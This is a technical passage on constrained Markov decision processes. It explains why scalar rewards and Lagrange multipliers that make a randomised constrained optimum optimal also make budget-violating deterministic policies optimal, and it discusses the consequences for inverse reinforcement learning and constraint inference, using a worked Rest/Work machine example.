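Under the theorem, a designer can still limit the size of the tie by choosing among the rewards that make a policy optimal. The smallest possible tie comes from a reward of 0 on every state-action pair that the policy uses and −1 on all others. One can call this the *support reward*, because a function's support is the set of points where it is not zero.

Under the support reward, a policy's return is minus the total frequency with which it uses state-action pairs that the target policy doesn't. The highest possible return is 0, and the policies that achieve it are those that use only the target's pairs. They form the smallest face containing the target. No reward that makes the target optimal has a smaller optimal set, because that set is always a face containing the target, and every such face contains the smallest one.

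For a deterministic policy, the smallest face is a single vertex, so the support reward makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The reward does not determine choices in states that the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues give an example in which two policies differ only in such a state, and no reward can make one better than the other.

For the machine's randomised optimum, the support reward penalises only *wait*, so all policies that always start earn 0. These policies make up the edge between alternating and continuing forever. Continuing with probability 0.6 is optimal, but so is continuing with probability 0.01 or 0.99. A reward can determine which actions the agent uses, but not how often it uses each.

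The reward-design algorithm of Abel and colleagues would detect this. It searches for a reward that gives all the target policies the same return and gives every policy that differs from one of them in a single action a return at least ε lower, with ε as large as possible. If the algorithm were extended to randomised targets, the returns of alternating and of continuing forever would both have to be at least ε below their own average, which is impossible for any positive ε.

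### Rewards that produce ties have measure zero

A reward r for an MDP with n state-action pairs is a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. Two different vertices u and v tie if r·(u − v) = 0. The solutions r of this linear equation form a *hyperplane*, a flat set with one dimension less than the space around it, like a line in a plane. A hyperplane has no volume, and neither does a union of finitely many hyperplanes. N vertices give at most N(N − 1)/2 hyperplanes, so the set of rewards for which at least two vertices tie has no volume, or *measure zero*.

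The machine has three vertices and three equations:

- alternating ties with continuing forever if r(start) + 2r(pause) = 3r(continue)
- waiting ties with alternating if 3r(wait) = 2r(start) + r(pause)
- waiting ties with continuing forever if 2r(wait) = r(start) + r(continue)

If we draw the four numbers at random from any distribution with a density, such as four independent normal distributions, with probability 1 none of the equations holds and a single deterministic behaviour is optimal. The randomised constrained optimum is optimal for the scalar reward only if alternating ties with continuing forever and 3r(wait) is at most 2r(start) + r(pause).

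Ties can be common in practice even though they have measure zero, because people don't draw rewards at random. They write zeros and round numbers, and if a robot earns a reward only for reaching a goal, all equally short routes tie. A designer may also have limited control over the reward. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a grid in which the designer can add a reward at only one square. Two routes pass through that square and end at the same goal, so they earn the same whatever the designer adds, and all the rewards available to this designer lie inside a hyperplane.

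### Inferring a reward from a policy that randomises

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes an expert's behaviour and infers rewards that would explain it. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) work with the *feasible reward set*, which contains every reward that makes the expert's policy optimal. Geometrically, this set is the *normal cone* at the expert's occupancy measure, which consists of all directions in which no point of the polytope lies further out than the expert's. They then fix the scale by restricting the rewards to non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

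The paper proves that the optimal set of every feasible reward is a face containing the expert. For rewards in the relative interior of the feasible set (away from its edges), the optimal set is exactly the smallest such face. The support reward is therefore typical, since almost every feasible reward has the same optimal set. One of the paper's proofs uses a version of the support reward that gives the same positive amount to every pair some demonstrator has used and zero to all others. The two versions are equivalent because frequencies always add up to 1, so adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change which policies are optimal.

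If the machine's expert alternates, an observer can conclude that 3r(continue) is at most r(start) + 2r(pause). If the expert sometimes continues and sometimes pauses, the observer can conclude that the two sides are equal, which is much more specific. In general, each extra action the expert uses removes one dimension from the normal cone. But the feasible set of rewards is the same whether the expert continues with probability 0.6, 0.1 or 0.99, so nobody can recover the probability from the reward.

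This also affects how to interpret measures of success. Kim and colleagues, whose method is meant for imperfect demonstrators, judge a learned reward by how far the true expert's return falls short of the best return under that reward. In a grid world with 20 hidden shortcuts, the shortfall dropped from 0.428 with one demonstrator to 0.002 with 20, the last of whom knew all the shortcuts. A constant reward would score 0, since it makes every policy optimal. To address this, they choose, among the feasible rewards, one that maximises the demonstrators' lead over a clearly worse baseline policy. This can make a deterministic expert's policy the only optimum, but no choice of reward can do the same for an expert who randomises to keep within a budget.

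### Designing a reward for a unique response

Wu and colleagues study reward design, in which a leader adds rewards to a follower's MDP and the follower then maximises its own return. In their main application, the leader defends a computer network by placing fake targets to mislead the follower, an attacker. If the attacker has several best responses, the leader's result depends on which one the attacker chooses. In one example, the leader spends its whole budget of 1 on a fake target, and the attacker can then earn 3 on either of two routes. The leader gets 1 if the attacker takes the route that passes the fake target and 0 if it takes the other.

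The remedy is to choose a reward in the interior of a *reward region*, the set of all rewards that make a given occupancy measure optimal. Wu and colleagues prove that such a reward has a unique best response. Roughly, if two occupancy measures tied, a tiny change in the reward could favour either of them, so the reward would lie on the boundary of both regions. With an interior reward, the best response also stays the same if the follower perceives the rewards slightly differently than the leader intended.

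The reward region of a randomised policy has no interior, because it lies within a hyperplane. A designer who wants a unique response must therefore aim for a deterministic policy. Wu and colleagues prove a related result for rewards that the leader can add only in certain states. Any reward that makes a randomised policy a best response also makes every deterministic policy built from its actions a best response, so searching the regions of deterministic policies is enough.

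They also show that if a randomised policy is the follower's best response that most favours the leader, the deterministic policies built from it are equally good for the leader. This is because the leader's payoff is also an expected return with no limit on cost, so it is linear and the averaging argument applies to it too. A leader who had to keep the follower's expected cost within a budget could not always replace the randomised policy with a deterministic one.

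### What the proofs assume

This result assumes a fixed list of actions. Suppose we give the machine another action in Work, *toss*, after which the environment continues with probability 0.6 and pauses with probability 0.4, at an expected cost of 0.6. With a reward of 0 for *start* and *toss* and −1 for everything else, the only optimal policy is to start and then always toss. This policy is deterministic, but the machine behaves exactly as it does under the randomised optimum, because the randomness is now in the transitions instead of the policy. However, the designer must first solve the constrained problem to find the probability 0.6. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* claims only that constrained MDPs cannot be recast as MDPs with identical states and actions.

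The proof from Bellman's equation also works for a continuum of states if the rewards are bounded and there are finitely many actions, with integrals in place of sums. An optimal policy can still randomise only between actions with a gap of 0, except in a set of states that it reaches with probability zero. With a continuum of states, however, the designer may not need a randomised policy. On the machine with the random dial, the deterministic rule of continuing when the dial shows less than 0.6 replaces the coin. A reward of −1 for every departure from this rule makes it the only optimum, apart from changes at dial readings that have probability zero.

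The proofs fix a start distribution, but varying it doesn't help the designer, because the values V*(i) and the gaps don't depend on where the process starts. Penalising only *wait* makes a continuation probability of 0.6 optimal, which is right for a start in Rest, but it also makes a probability of 1/3 optimal, which is right for a start in Work. Choosing the discount factor doesn't help either, because the theorem holds for every γ. Abel and colleagues prove something similar for sets of policies: no reward can express some sets, even if the designer can also choose the discount factor or the transitions.

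The result also requires the agent to see the state. A machine that can't tell Rest from Work and has no memory can only switch with some fixed probability q. If *start* earns 1, *pause* earns −2 and the other actions earn 0, the flow equations give a return of (q − q²)/(1 + 2q). This is 0 at q = 0 and q = 1, and largest at q ≈ 0.37, where it is about 0.13. So a scalar Markov reward can make a randomised policy the only optimum when the agent can't see the state. This happens because the machine's occupancy measures form a curve inside the polytope, and a linear function can have its maximum in the middle of a curve. With the same reward, a machine that sees its state would do best to start once and continue forever, earning 1/2.

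Finally, the objective must be an expected sum of fixed numbers. If it includes a bonus for randomness, or if the reward depends on the agent's history, a randomised policy can be the only optimum. The rewards also must not depend on the policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who always chooses each move with probability 1/3, every strategy has expected winnings of 0. Against a real opponent, choosing uniformly is the only safe strategy because the opponent could notice and exploit any other pattern.

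## Why the tied policies include ones that break the constraint

A tie would do little harm if every tied policy kept within the budget. The agent might not follow the exact policy the designer wanted, but it would do nothing the designer had ruled out. In the Rest/Work machine, though, the tie includes continuing forever, at twice the permitted cost. Something similar happens in every constrained problem that can't be solved without randomising:

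*Suppose that no deterministic policy is a constrained optimum. Then any scalar Markov reward that makes a constrained optimum optimal also makes optimal a deterministic policy that breaks at least one constraint.*

The argument in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows only that some deterministic policy ties with the constrained optimum. That policy could break a constraint, or it could satisfy them all but earn too little, as alternating does. The theorem shows that at least one of the tied policies breaks a constraint.

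Let x be the occupancy measure of the constrained optimum, R the reward of the constrained problem, and r the scalar reward that the designer uses instead. Write x as a weighted average of different vertices, all with positive weights. As in the earlier proof, these vertices are all optimal under r. Suppose they all satisfied every constraint. Since x earns the most R among policies that satisfy the constraints, no vertex could earn more than R·x. Their weighted average is R·x, so each would have to earn exactly that. Each would then be a constrained optimum that belongs to a deterministic policy, which contradicts the assumption. So at least one vertex breaks a constraint.

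Any vertex in the average that satisfies the constraints earns strictly less than R·x, so some vertex that violates one must earn strictly more. The tied policies therefore always include one that does better at the original task than the constrained optimum by breaking a constraint. In the machine, continuing forever earns 1/2, while the constrained optimum earns 5/12.

### When the tied policies are harmless

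Suppose the machine's budget is 0 and Rest has two identical start buttons. The best behaviour is to alternate between starting and pausing, and a policy that does this while choosing the button by coin toss is a randomised constrained optimum. With a reward of −1 for *wait* and *continue* and 0 for everything else, the tied deterministic policies press one button or the other and then pause, so they all have zero cost and meet the constraint. The theorem doesn't apply here, because some deterministic policies are also constrained optima.

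The condition is also necessary. If some deterministic policy is a constrained optimum, its support reward makes its behaviour the only optimal one, and that behaviour satisfies every constraint. The designer can then aim for that policy.

In such a problem, a reward that makes a particular randomised optimum optimal can still be forced to make a policy that breaks the constraint optimal too. Suppose a single decision has three actions, with reward and cost both equal to 0 for the first, 1/2 for the second and 1 for the third, and a budget of 1/2. Always taking the second action is optimal. Tossing a fair coin between the other two is equally good, but any reward that makes the coin toss optimal also makes it optimal to always take the third action, which exceeds the budget. In general, if no vertex of the smallest face containing a constrained optimum x breaks a constraint, then every vertex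 of that face is a constrained optimum. This follows from the proof above, because each vertex of the face has positive weight in some average of the vertices that gives x.

### One policy over the budget and one under it

With a single budget and no deterministic constrained optimum, the tie includes deterministic policies on both sides of the budget. The first step is to show that the constrained optimum spends its whole budget. Suppose it had some left over. Then mixing in a little of any policy with more reward would raise the reward and still fit the budget, so no policy can earn more, even without a budget. All the vertices in the constrained optimum's average would then be equally good. Their average cost would be below the budget, so at least one would be within it, and that vertex would be a deterministic constrained optimum, which we assumed does not exist.

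The costs of the vertices therefore average to exactly the budget, and since one is above it, another must be below it. In the machine example, the budget is 1/4, continuing forever has a cost of 1/2, and alternating has a cost of 0. An agent that maximises a reward under which these two policies tie may settle on either. It then either continues forever at twice the budget, or alternates and gets a reward of 1/3 instead of the achievable 5/12, which is a fifth less.

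For every budget strictly between 0 and 1/2, the constrained optimum lies on the edge between the same two policies. The one that breaks the budget always has cost 1/2, so it exceeds a smaller budget by a larger factor. With a budget of 1/10, its cost is five times the budget.

With several constraints, a policy in the tie may break one and keep to the others. The maintenance version of the machine shows this. It has the budget of 1/4 on *continue* and must also spend at least 1/6 of its discounted time on *wait*. Its optimum earns 13/36 and uses all four actions, so any reward that makes it optimal makes all three deterministic behaviours optimal too:

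| Behaviour | *Continue* (at most 1/4) | *Wait* (at least 1/6) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait forever | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate | 0 | 0 (too low) | 1/3 |
| Continue forever | 1/2 (too high) | 0 (too low) | 1/2 |

Alternating, which was the harmless policy when there was only a budget, now breaks the maintenance rule.

### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which every deterministic policy breaks a constraint. An agent moves between three regions, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. In the long run, it must spend at least a third of its time in R₁ and at least a third in R₂, while maximising its time in R₀. The best it can do is spend a third of its time in each region, which it achieves by tossing a fair coin in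 every region to choose its next move.

Suppose the designer drops the two limits and instead pays 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂. A deterministic policy that starts in R₀ can behave in only four ways:

| Behaviour | Time in R₀, R₁, R₂ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle between R₀ and R₁ | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | (1 + λ₁)/2 |
| Shuttle between R₀ and R₂ | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | (1 + λ₂)/2 |
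| Stay in R₁ | 0, 1, 0 | λ₁ |
| Stay in R₂ | 0, 0, 1 | λ₂ |

Each of these four policies completely neglects one of the two monitored regions, so each breaks exactly one limit. Averaging them with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6 has the agent spend a third of its time in each region. A reward that makes the coin-tossing policy optimal must therefore reward all four policies equally, which requires λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. But then the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step whatever it does, so all policies are optimal. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues call the result a tautology, since it doesn't show how to find the right policy.

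They reach the same weights by going through the alternatives. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time in R₀, which leaves too little for the other two regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. Their list leaves out some ties, which the averaging argument covers. For example, if both weights are 2, the agent enters either R₁ or R₂ and never leaves. If it chooses by tossing a coin, it spends an expected half of its time in each, so it meets both limits on average, but it spends no time in R₀, where the constrained optimum spends a third.

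Giving each move its own reward doesn't help either. The coin-tossing policy makes each of the six possible moves a sixth of the time, and so does the average of the four deterministic behaviours, using the same weights as before.

The coin-tossing policy is one of many constrained optima. Suppose the agent goes from R₀ to R₁ with probability p and to R₂ otherwise, leaves R₁ with probability p, and leaves R₂ with probability 1 − p. In the long run, it enters each region as often as it leaves it, so the share of time in R₁ times p equals the share in R₀ times p, and likewise for R₂ with 1 − p. All three shares are therefore equal, and every p strictly between 0 and 1 gives an optimal policy. With p = 0.9, the agent usually goes to R₁ and leaves it quickly, but it lingers in R₂ when it goes there. If the agent starts in R₀, there are no other memoryless optima.

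All of them randomise in all three regions, even though there are only two limits. The bound of one randomised state per constraint, which holds for discounted problems, fails here because the two ends of the family aren't optimal. At p = 0, for example, the agent moves back and forth between R₀ and R₂ and never reaches R₁. The same difficulty with long-run averages arose when the Rest/Work machine could not wait half the time and continue the other half.

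### What this means for learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning can fail even with perfect data if the expert randomises to keep within a limit. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that, in some constrained problems, every reward the method could infer has optimal policies that break the constraints. Their example has one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0. One cost counts the first action, another counts the second, and each may be at most 1/2 on average. Only choosing the two actions with equal probability meets both limits. Any reward that makes this policy optimal must be the same for both actions, so always taking the first action is also optimal, even though its cost is then 1, twice the limit.

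In this example, no deterministic policy meets the limits, so any deterministic optimum is unsafe. Lindner and colleagues also argue more generally from the fact that unconstrained problems always have a deterministic optimum. That isn't quite enough, because the deterministic optimum could be safe but inferior, like alternating. The averaging argument covers that case and extends their result to every finite problem without a deterministic constrained optimum.

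Lindner and colleagues prove that when several tasks share a limit, there may be no single penalty that can replace it when added to each task's reward, even if the rewards are known. They use the same two actions and two tasks. The first task gives a reward of 1 for either action, and the second gives 0 for the first action and 1 for the second. The coin toss is the only permitted policy in both. To make it optimal in the first task, the penalty must be the same for both actions, but to make it optimal in the second, the penalties must differ by 1.

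The Rest/Work machine has the same problem. Suppose that each step in Work earns 1 in one task and 2 in another. The constrained optimum is the same in both, and it requires alternating to tie with continuing forever, which happens only if r(start) + 2r(pause) = 3r(continue). Write a, b and d for the amounts that the shared penalty adds to *start*, *pause* and *continue*. The two tasks then require

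a + 2(1 + b) = 3(1 + d)

a + 2(2 + b) = 3(2 + d)

and subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2 = 3.

### Inferring the limits instead of a reward

CoCoRL, a method by Lindner and colleagues, infers constraints directly from several demonstrations that all respect the same unknown limits but may pursue different, unknown goals. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, so if several policies respect a limit, any mixture of them does too. CoCoRL therefore treats all weighted averages of the demonstrations as safe. These averages form a polytope, and the inequalities that describe its sides become the constraints of a constrained MDP that the agent can solve for any new reward.

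If the machine's only demonstration is its randomised optimum, CoCoRL allows only that policy, while inverse reinforcement learning can't exclude continuing forever. More demonstrations enlarge the safe set. Suppose the first operator waits forever, the second alternates, the third follows the randomised optimum, and the fourth, who dislikes pausing, starts with probability 1/3 and then continues forever. Their policies are the four corners of the set of policies that cost at most 1/4, so CoCoRL recovers the budget exactly without knowing what the cost is.

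The safety guarantee holds as long as the demonstrations are safe, even if they aren't optimal. Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set would be safe in general. For any policy outside the set, there are costs and rewards under which all the demonstrations are optimal and that policy breaks a limit. Their proof that the agent eventually loses no reward needs further assumptions, such as that the demonstrators are exactly optimal and that their rewards come from the same distribution as the agent's new tasks. If the true safe set has N corners, the chance of any loss is then at most δ after log(δ/N)/log(1 − δ/N) demonstrations. For N = 4 and δ = 0.1, that is 146 demonstrations in the worst case.

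They compared CoCoRL with inverse reinforcement learning in small grids and in a driving simulator:

| | Gridworld | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | 10 × 10 cells, 20 of them goals | Four-way junction with other cars |
| Constraints | Four, on visits to 10 "limited" cells | Speeding and driving too close, at most 0.2 each; collisions, at most 0.05; leaving the road, at most 0.1 |
| Changed task | New goals | Going straight on, after demonstrations of left and right turns only |
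| Changed environment | Moves always succeed, after training in which 20% were random | Aggressive drivers instead of defensive ones |
| Random seeds | 100 | 5 |

The comparison included three versions of inverse reinforcement learning. The first inferred a separate reward from each demonstration and added the average of these rewards to the new task's reward. The second split each inferred reward into an individual part and a shared penalty. The third was given the demonstrators' true rewards and inferred only the shared penalty. The comparison also included an idealised imitator that reused the best demonstrated policy.

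In the grids, CoCoRL always returned safe policies and approached the best safe reward as the number of demonstrations grew. Lindner and colleagues report that none of the inverse reinforcement learning methods learned safe policies, but one of their additional plots, for grids where nothing changed, shows an exception. With enough demonstrations, the two versions that didn't know the true rewards became safe, though they earned less than they could have. The version that knew the true rewards earned a high reward but stayed unsafe. The imitator matched CoCoRL until the environment changed, when it became unsafe.

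In the driving simulator, CoCoRL was again safe in all three settings and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. Sometimes its optimiser found no policy inside the safe set, and the car stood still before the junction, which is safe but earns nothing. Inverse reinforcement learning earned decent rewards but often broke the constraints. It usually avoided crashes, which also reduce the reward, but disregarded limits that conflicted with the reward, such as those on speed and distance. Violations became much more frequent when the task changed. Lindner and colleagues think this is probably because the learned penalty no longer had the right size, which fits their result about shared penalties.

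These experiments don't isolate the effect of ties. The main versions of inverse reinforcement learning used the *maximum entropy* method, which assumes that the demonstrator also values randomness, so the demonstrator need not be optimal for the inferred reward alone. In 3 × 3 grids, Lindner and colleagues also tried a *maximum margin* method, which searches for a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal. Its policies got slightly more reward than the maximum entropy ones but were even less safe. The demonstrations were synthetic, and CoCoRL depends on the designer choosing features that capture the constraints.

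### Recent methods and what they assume

Most work on inferring constraints assumes that the demonstrator's reward is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the task as recovering the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. This is a strong assumption, but it makes the tied policies that break a limit useful. Continuing forever earns more reward than the expert does, so if the expert is optimal, a constraint must forbid it.

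*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) builds on this idea. Its method learns a model of the environment from safe demonstrations, uses it to generate nearby behaviour that would earn more reward, and treats that behaviour as evidence of what the constraint forbids, without trying anything unsafe in the real environment. According to the paper, earlier control theory methods need few demonstrations but usually require a known model of the environment and a known form of constraint. Earlier reinforcement learning methods are more flexible but often explore, and may break the constraint while learning. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) also needs no unsafe examples, but assumes that the demonstrations are approximately optimal compared with similar behaviour.

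Zhang and colleagues assume that the constraint holds at every step, with certainty. In a finite MDP, such a constraint rules out certain state-action pairs. The policies that never use these pairs form a face of the occupancy polytope, so some vertex of that face is a constrained optimum and randomising is unnecessary. A large enough penalty on the forbidden pairs makes every policy that uses them suboptimal. The violation theorem does not apply to such problems.

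Looking for forbidden actions fails when the budget is on average cost. The machine's expert uses *continue* itself, so the action can't be forbidden outright, and continuing forever is wrong only because it uses the action too often. A rule for single steps must either allow *continue* in Work, and then the machine continues forever, or forbid it, and then the machine alternates.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, assume observable rewards and safe demonstrations. They train a classifier to estimate how likely a state is to belong with those the expert visited, instead of trying to recover the constraint. In states that seem unfamiliar, they replace the task reward with a safety penalty. The machine's expert visits both Rest and Work, so a perfect classifier of this kind would accept both states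 and couldn't detect that the machine was continuing too often.

The 2025 paper on control barrier functions starts from a formulation that allows for averages. It looks for the policy with the highest known reward among those whose expected cost, under every candidate constraint function, is no higher than the expert's, so the expert's average is the budget. The result depends on which functions are candidates, and the paper considers only functions of the state. For the machine, these can limit the discounted time spent in Work to the expert's 5/12, but a machine that starts with probability 5/7 and then continues forever also spends 5/12 of its time there. It earns as much as the expert, and its cost is 5/12 instead of 1/4. If the candidates could also depend on actions, one of them would count *continue*, and the expert's policy would be the only solution.

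## The optimal Lagrange multiplier and how little breaks its tie

When a designer knows the reward, the cost and the budget, a classical method produces a scalar reward under which the constrained optimum is optimal. It subtracts a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward, and the right multiple is the optimal *Lagrange multiplier*. Like any other such reward, this one also makes some policy that exceeds the budget optimal, unless a deterministic policy already solves the problem. How much harm this does depends on how exact the multiplier has to be, and on what the agent does when the multiplier is slightly wrong.

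### The Lagrangian and the dual problem

For a policy π and a price λ of at least 0, the *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − b).

L subtracts λ for each unit of cost above the budget and adds λ for each unit below it. For a fixed λ, the term λb is the same for every policy, so the policies that maximise L are the optimal policies of an ordinary MDP whose reward for each state-action pair is the original reward minus λ times the cost. This reward is called the *scalarised reward*.

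Let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches with multiplier λ. For a policy that keeps to the budget, L is at least the policy's reward, so d(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward within the budget. The *dual problem* is to find the multiplier λ* that gives the lowest bound.

In the Rest/Work machine with a budget of 1/4, the scalarised reward is 0 for *wait* and *start*, 1 for *pause* and 1 − λ for *continue*. Waiting forever earns 0, alternating earns 1/3 and continuing forever earns (1 − λ)/2, so

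d(λ) = λ/4 + max(1/3, (1 − λ)/2).

The bound is 1/2 at λ = 0, falls to 5/12 at λ = 1/3, and then rises. So λ* = 1/3, and the lowest bound equals what the constrained optimum earns.

Finding λ* is easy in principle. For each deterministic policy, L is a straight line in λ, and d is the maximum of these finitely many lines. So d is convex and piecewise linear, and any local minimum is also a global minimum. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) prove the same in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* for a related setting, where an agent has several rewards and the goal is to maximise its smallest return.

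### Why there is no duality gap

The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest bound and the best constrained reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) establishes that the gap is zero for a general class of policies, and approximately zero when the policies come from a rich enough parametrised family. Expected return is not a concave function of the action probabilities, which could have produced a gap, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider this possibility and rule it out. Altman shows that, under suitable conditions, the gap is also zero with countably many states.

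For a finite MDP with one constraint, a drawing is enough to prove it. Each policy is a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. Both are linear in the occupancy measure, so the points fill a convex polygon, and each corner belongs to a deterministic policy. The machine's polygon is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/2).

Let v(b) be the best reward for a budget of b. The function v is concave, since mixing the best policies for two budgets earns the average of their rewards at no more than the average budget. We can therefore draw a straight line through the point (b, v(b)) that has no part of the polygon above it. Call its slope λ*. It isn't negative, because a larger budget never lowers the best reward. Every policy π then satisfies

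V_r(π) ≤ v(b) + λ*(V_c(π) − b),

which is the same as L(π, λ*) ≤ v(b). Hence d(λ*) is at most v(b), and since no bound can be lower than v(b), the two are equal.

The result depends on allowing randomised policies. If we allow only deterministic ones, d(λ) stays the same, because some deterministic policy always attains the maximum. The lowest bound for the machine is still 5/12, but the best deterministic policy within the budget earns 1/3, which is 1/12 less. The dual problem therefore gives the value 5/12 but not a policy that earns it.

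### The scalarisation fallacy

It is tempting to go further and argue as follows:

1. The constrained problem amounts to choosing π so as to maximise the lowest value of L(π, λ) over all λ ≥ 0. For a policy over the budget, this lowest value is minus infinity. For a policy within the budget, it is the policy's reward.
2. Let π* be a constrained optimum and λ* the optimal multiplier. Then π* maximises L(π, λ*).
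3. To find a constrained optimum, we can therefore compute λ* and solve the ordinary MDP with the scalarised reward.

The first two steps are correct, but the third needs the converse of the second, namely that every policy that maximises L(π, λ*) is a constrained optimum. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the argument "seriously flawed", because the ordinary MDP also has a deterministic solution, which need not be a constrained optimum. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "scalarization fallacy". Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that the constrained optima are a subset of the policies that maximise L(π, λ*), and that the two sets are guaranteed to be equal only if a single policy maximises it.

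A policy that maximises L(π, λ*) is a constrained optimum exactly when it also stays within the budget and satisfies λ*(V_c(π) − b) = 0 (*complementary slackness*). When λ* is positive, the policy's cost must equal the budget. For the machine, this means picking the policy with a cost of 1/4 from all the policies that always start. The designer therefore still needs the budget to choose a policy, even though the reward was meant to replace it.

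A policy that ties for optimal under the scalarised reward can be worse, by the original objective, than one that scores lower. In an example from Park and colleagues, an agent in a single state has three actions, which earn 3 and 0, 0 and 3, and 1 and 1 under two rewards. It wants to maximise the smaller of its two returns. The best policy chooses between the first two actions with equal probability and averages 3/2 under each reward. The dual problem correctly gives the value 3/2, with a weight of 1/2 on each reward. Under these weights, the first two actions score 3/2 and the third scores 1. An agent that maximises the weighted reward may therefore always take the first action, which makes its smaller return 0, although the third action would have guaranteed 1.

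The same difficulty arises in research on multiple objectives, where a policy is called *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, cite a proof that maximising weighted sums of the rewards, with varying weights, can reach every Pareto optimal policy if randomising is allowed. They add that the weights sometimes give poor control over which policy results. The machine is an extreme case. If we want high reward and low cost, the Pareto optimal policies are those that always start. A multiplier of 1/3 reaches all of them at once, and every other positive multiplier reaches only one, either alternating or continuing forever.

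### The saddle point

One can also read the Lagrangian as a game, in which one player chooses the policy and wants L to be high, while the other chooses the multiplier and wants L to be low. A *saddle point* is a pair (π*, λ*) at which neither player gains by changing only their own choice:

L(π, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ*) ≤ L(π*, λ) for every policy π and every λ ≥ 0.

For the machine, the pair consists of the policy that continues with probability 0.6 and the multiplier 1/3, and L there equals 5/12.

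The earlier game of rock-paper-scissors has the same structure. If Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, uniform play and always choosing rock are both best responses for Alice. A mixed strategy can never be a *strict* best response, one that beats every alternative, because its payoff is the average of the payoffs of the moves it mixes. Uniform play differs from Alice's other best responses in that Bob can't exploit it by switching to another strategy.

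The same test separates the machine's tied policies. With a budget of 1/4, the Lagrangian depends on the multiplier as follows:

- continuing forever: L = 1/2 − λ/4, which falls without limit as λ grows
- alternating: L = 1/3 + λ/4, which falls to 1/3 at λ = 0
- continuing with probability 0.6: L = 5/12 for every λ, since the cost equals the budget

Only the last policy guarantees 5/12. But a scalar reward fixes λ in advance. This is like telling Alice that Bob will always play uniformly, which removes her only reason to play uniformly herself.

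### Kinks and the stretches between them

How exact the multiplier must be depends on the budget. For the machine, the best reward is

v(b) = 1/3 + b/3 for budgets from 0 to 1/2,

and it stays at 1/2 for larger budgets. In any finite MDP with one constraint, v follows the upper edge of the polygon of costs and rewards, so it is concave and consists of finitely many straight pieces. The optimal multipliers for a budget are the slopes of all the lines that touch the graph of v there without passing below it anywhere.

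At a *kink*, where two pieces meet, every slope between those of the two pieces is an optimal multiplier. The kink is a corner of the polygon, so a deterministic policy is optimal, and any multiplier strictly between the two slopes makes it the only optimal policy. Strictly between two kinks, the slope of the piece is the only optimal multiplier, and the optimum is randomised.

The machine has no kink strictly between its lowest and highest useful budgets, so a simpler problem shows the contrast better. An agent chooses once among three actions, which earn 0, 3/4 and 1 and cost 0, 1/2 and 1. The slope of v is 3/2 for budgets between 0 and 1/2, and it is 1/2 for budgets between 1/2 and 1.

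| Budget | Multipliers that work | Scalarised reward of the three actions | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/2 | 0, 1/4, 0 at λ = 1 | Second action |
| 1/4 | 3/2 only | 0, 0, −1/2 | Coin toss between the first two |

With a budget of 1/2, a designer who aims for a multiplier of 1 can be wrong by 0.4 in either direction and the agent still takes the second action. With a budget of 1/4, any error in the multiplier breaks the tie.

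The rule excludes some degenerate cases. Two deterministic policies can have the same cost and the same reward, like those that press different but identical start buttons. They stay tied even inside the interval, though the tie is harmless. A deterministic policy can also lie in the middle of a straight piece. If the second action earns 1/2 instead of 3/4, the kink disappears and all three actions tie at λ = 1. The second action is still optimal for a budget of 1/2, but no multiplier singles it out. (A reward that isn't of the form "reward minus λ times cost" can, for instance the support reward.)

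At the lowest feasible budget, the interval for λ has no upper limit. With a budget of 0, for example, any λ above 1/3 makes the machine alternate. Proofs of zero duality gap often exclude this case by assuming, as *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (2020) does, that some policy stays strictly below the limits. When the budget exceeds what the best unconstrained policy uses, λ* is 0 and the constraint has no effect.

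Moskovitz and colleagues make an exception to the fallacy for limits close to the highest or lowest possible value, where one reward dominates and the solution closely matches that of an ordinary MDP. But this exception needs a qualification for the machine. With a budget of 0.01, alternating loses only 1% of the best reward, but a multiplier slightly below 1/3 makes the machine continue forever, at 50 times the budget. At such budgets, the method is safe only if the designer sets the multiplier too high rather than too low.

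There are only finitely many kinks, so almost every budget that restricts the agent falls between two of them. A designer who picks a budget without regard to the kinks will therefore almost always need a reward that produces a tie, even though such rewards have measure zero among all rewards.

### Sweeping the multiplier

The table below shows what the machine does with a budget of 1/4 as the multiplier varies around 1/3. The last column gives the selected policy's lead over the constrained optimum in scalarised reward.

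| Multiplier | Optimal behaviour | Reward | Cost | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Continue forever | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.083 |
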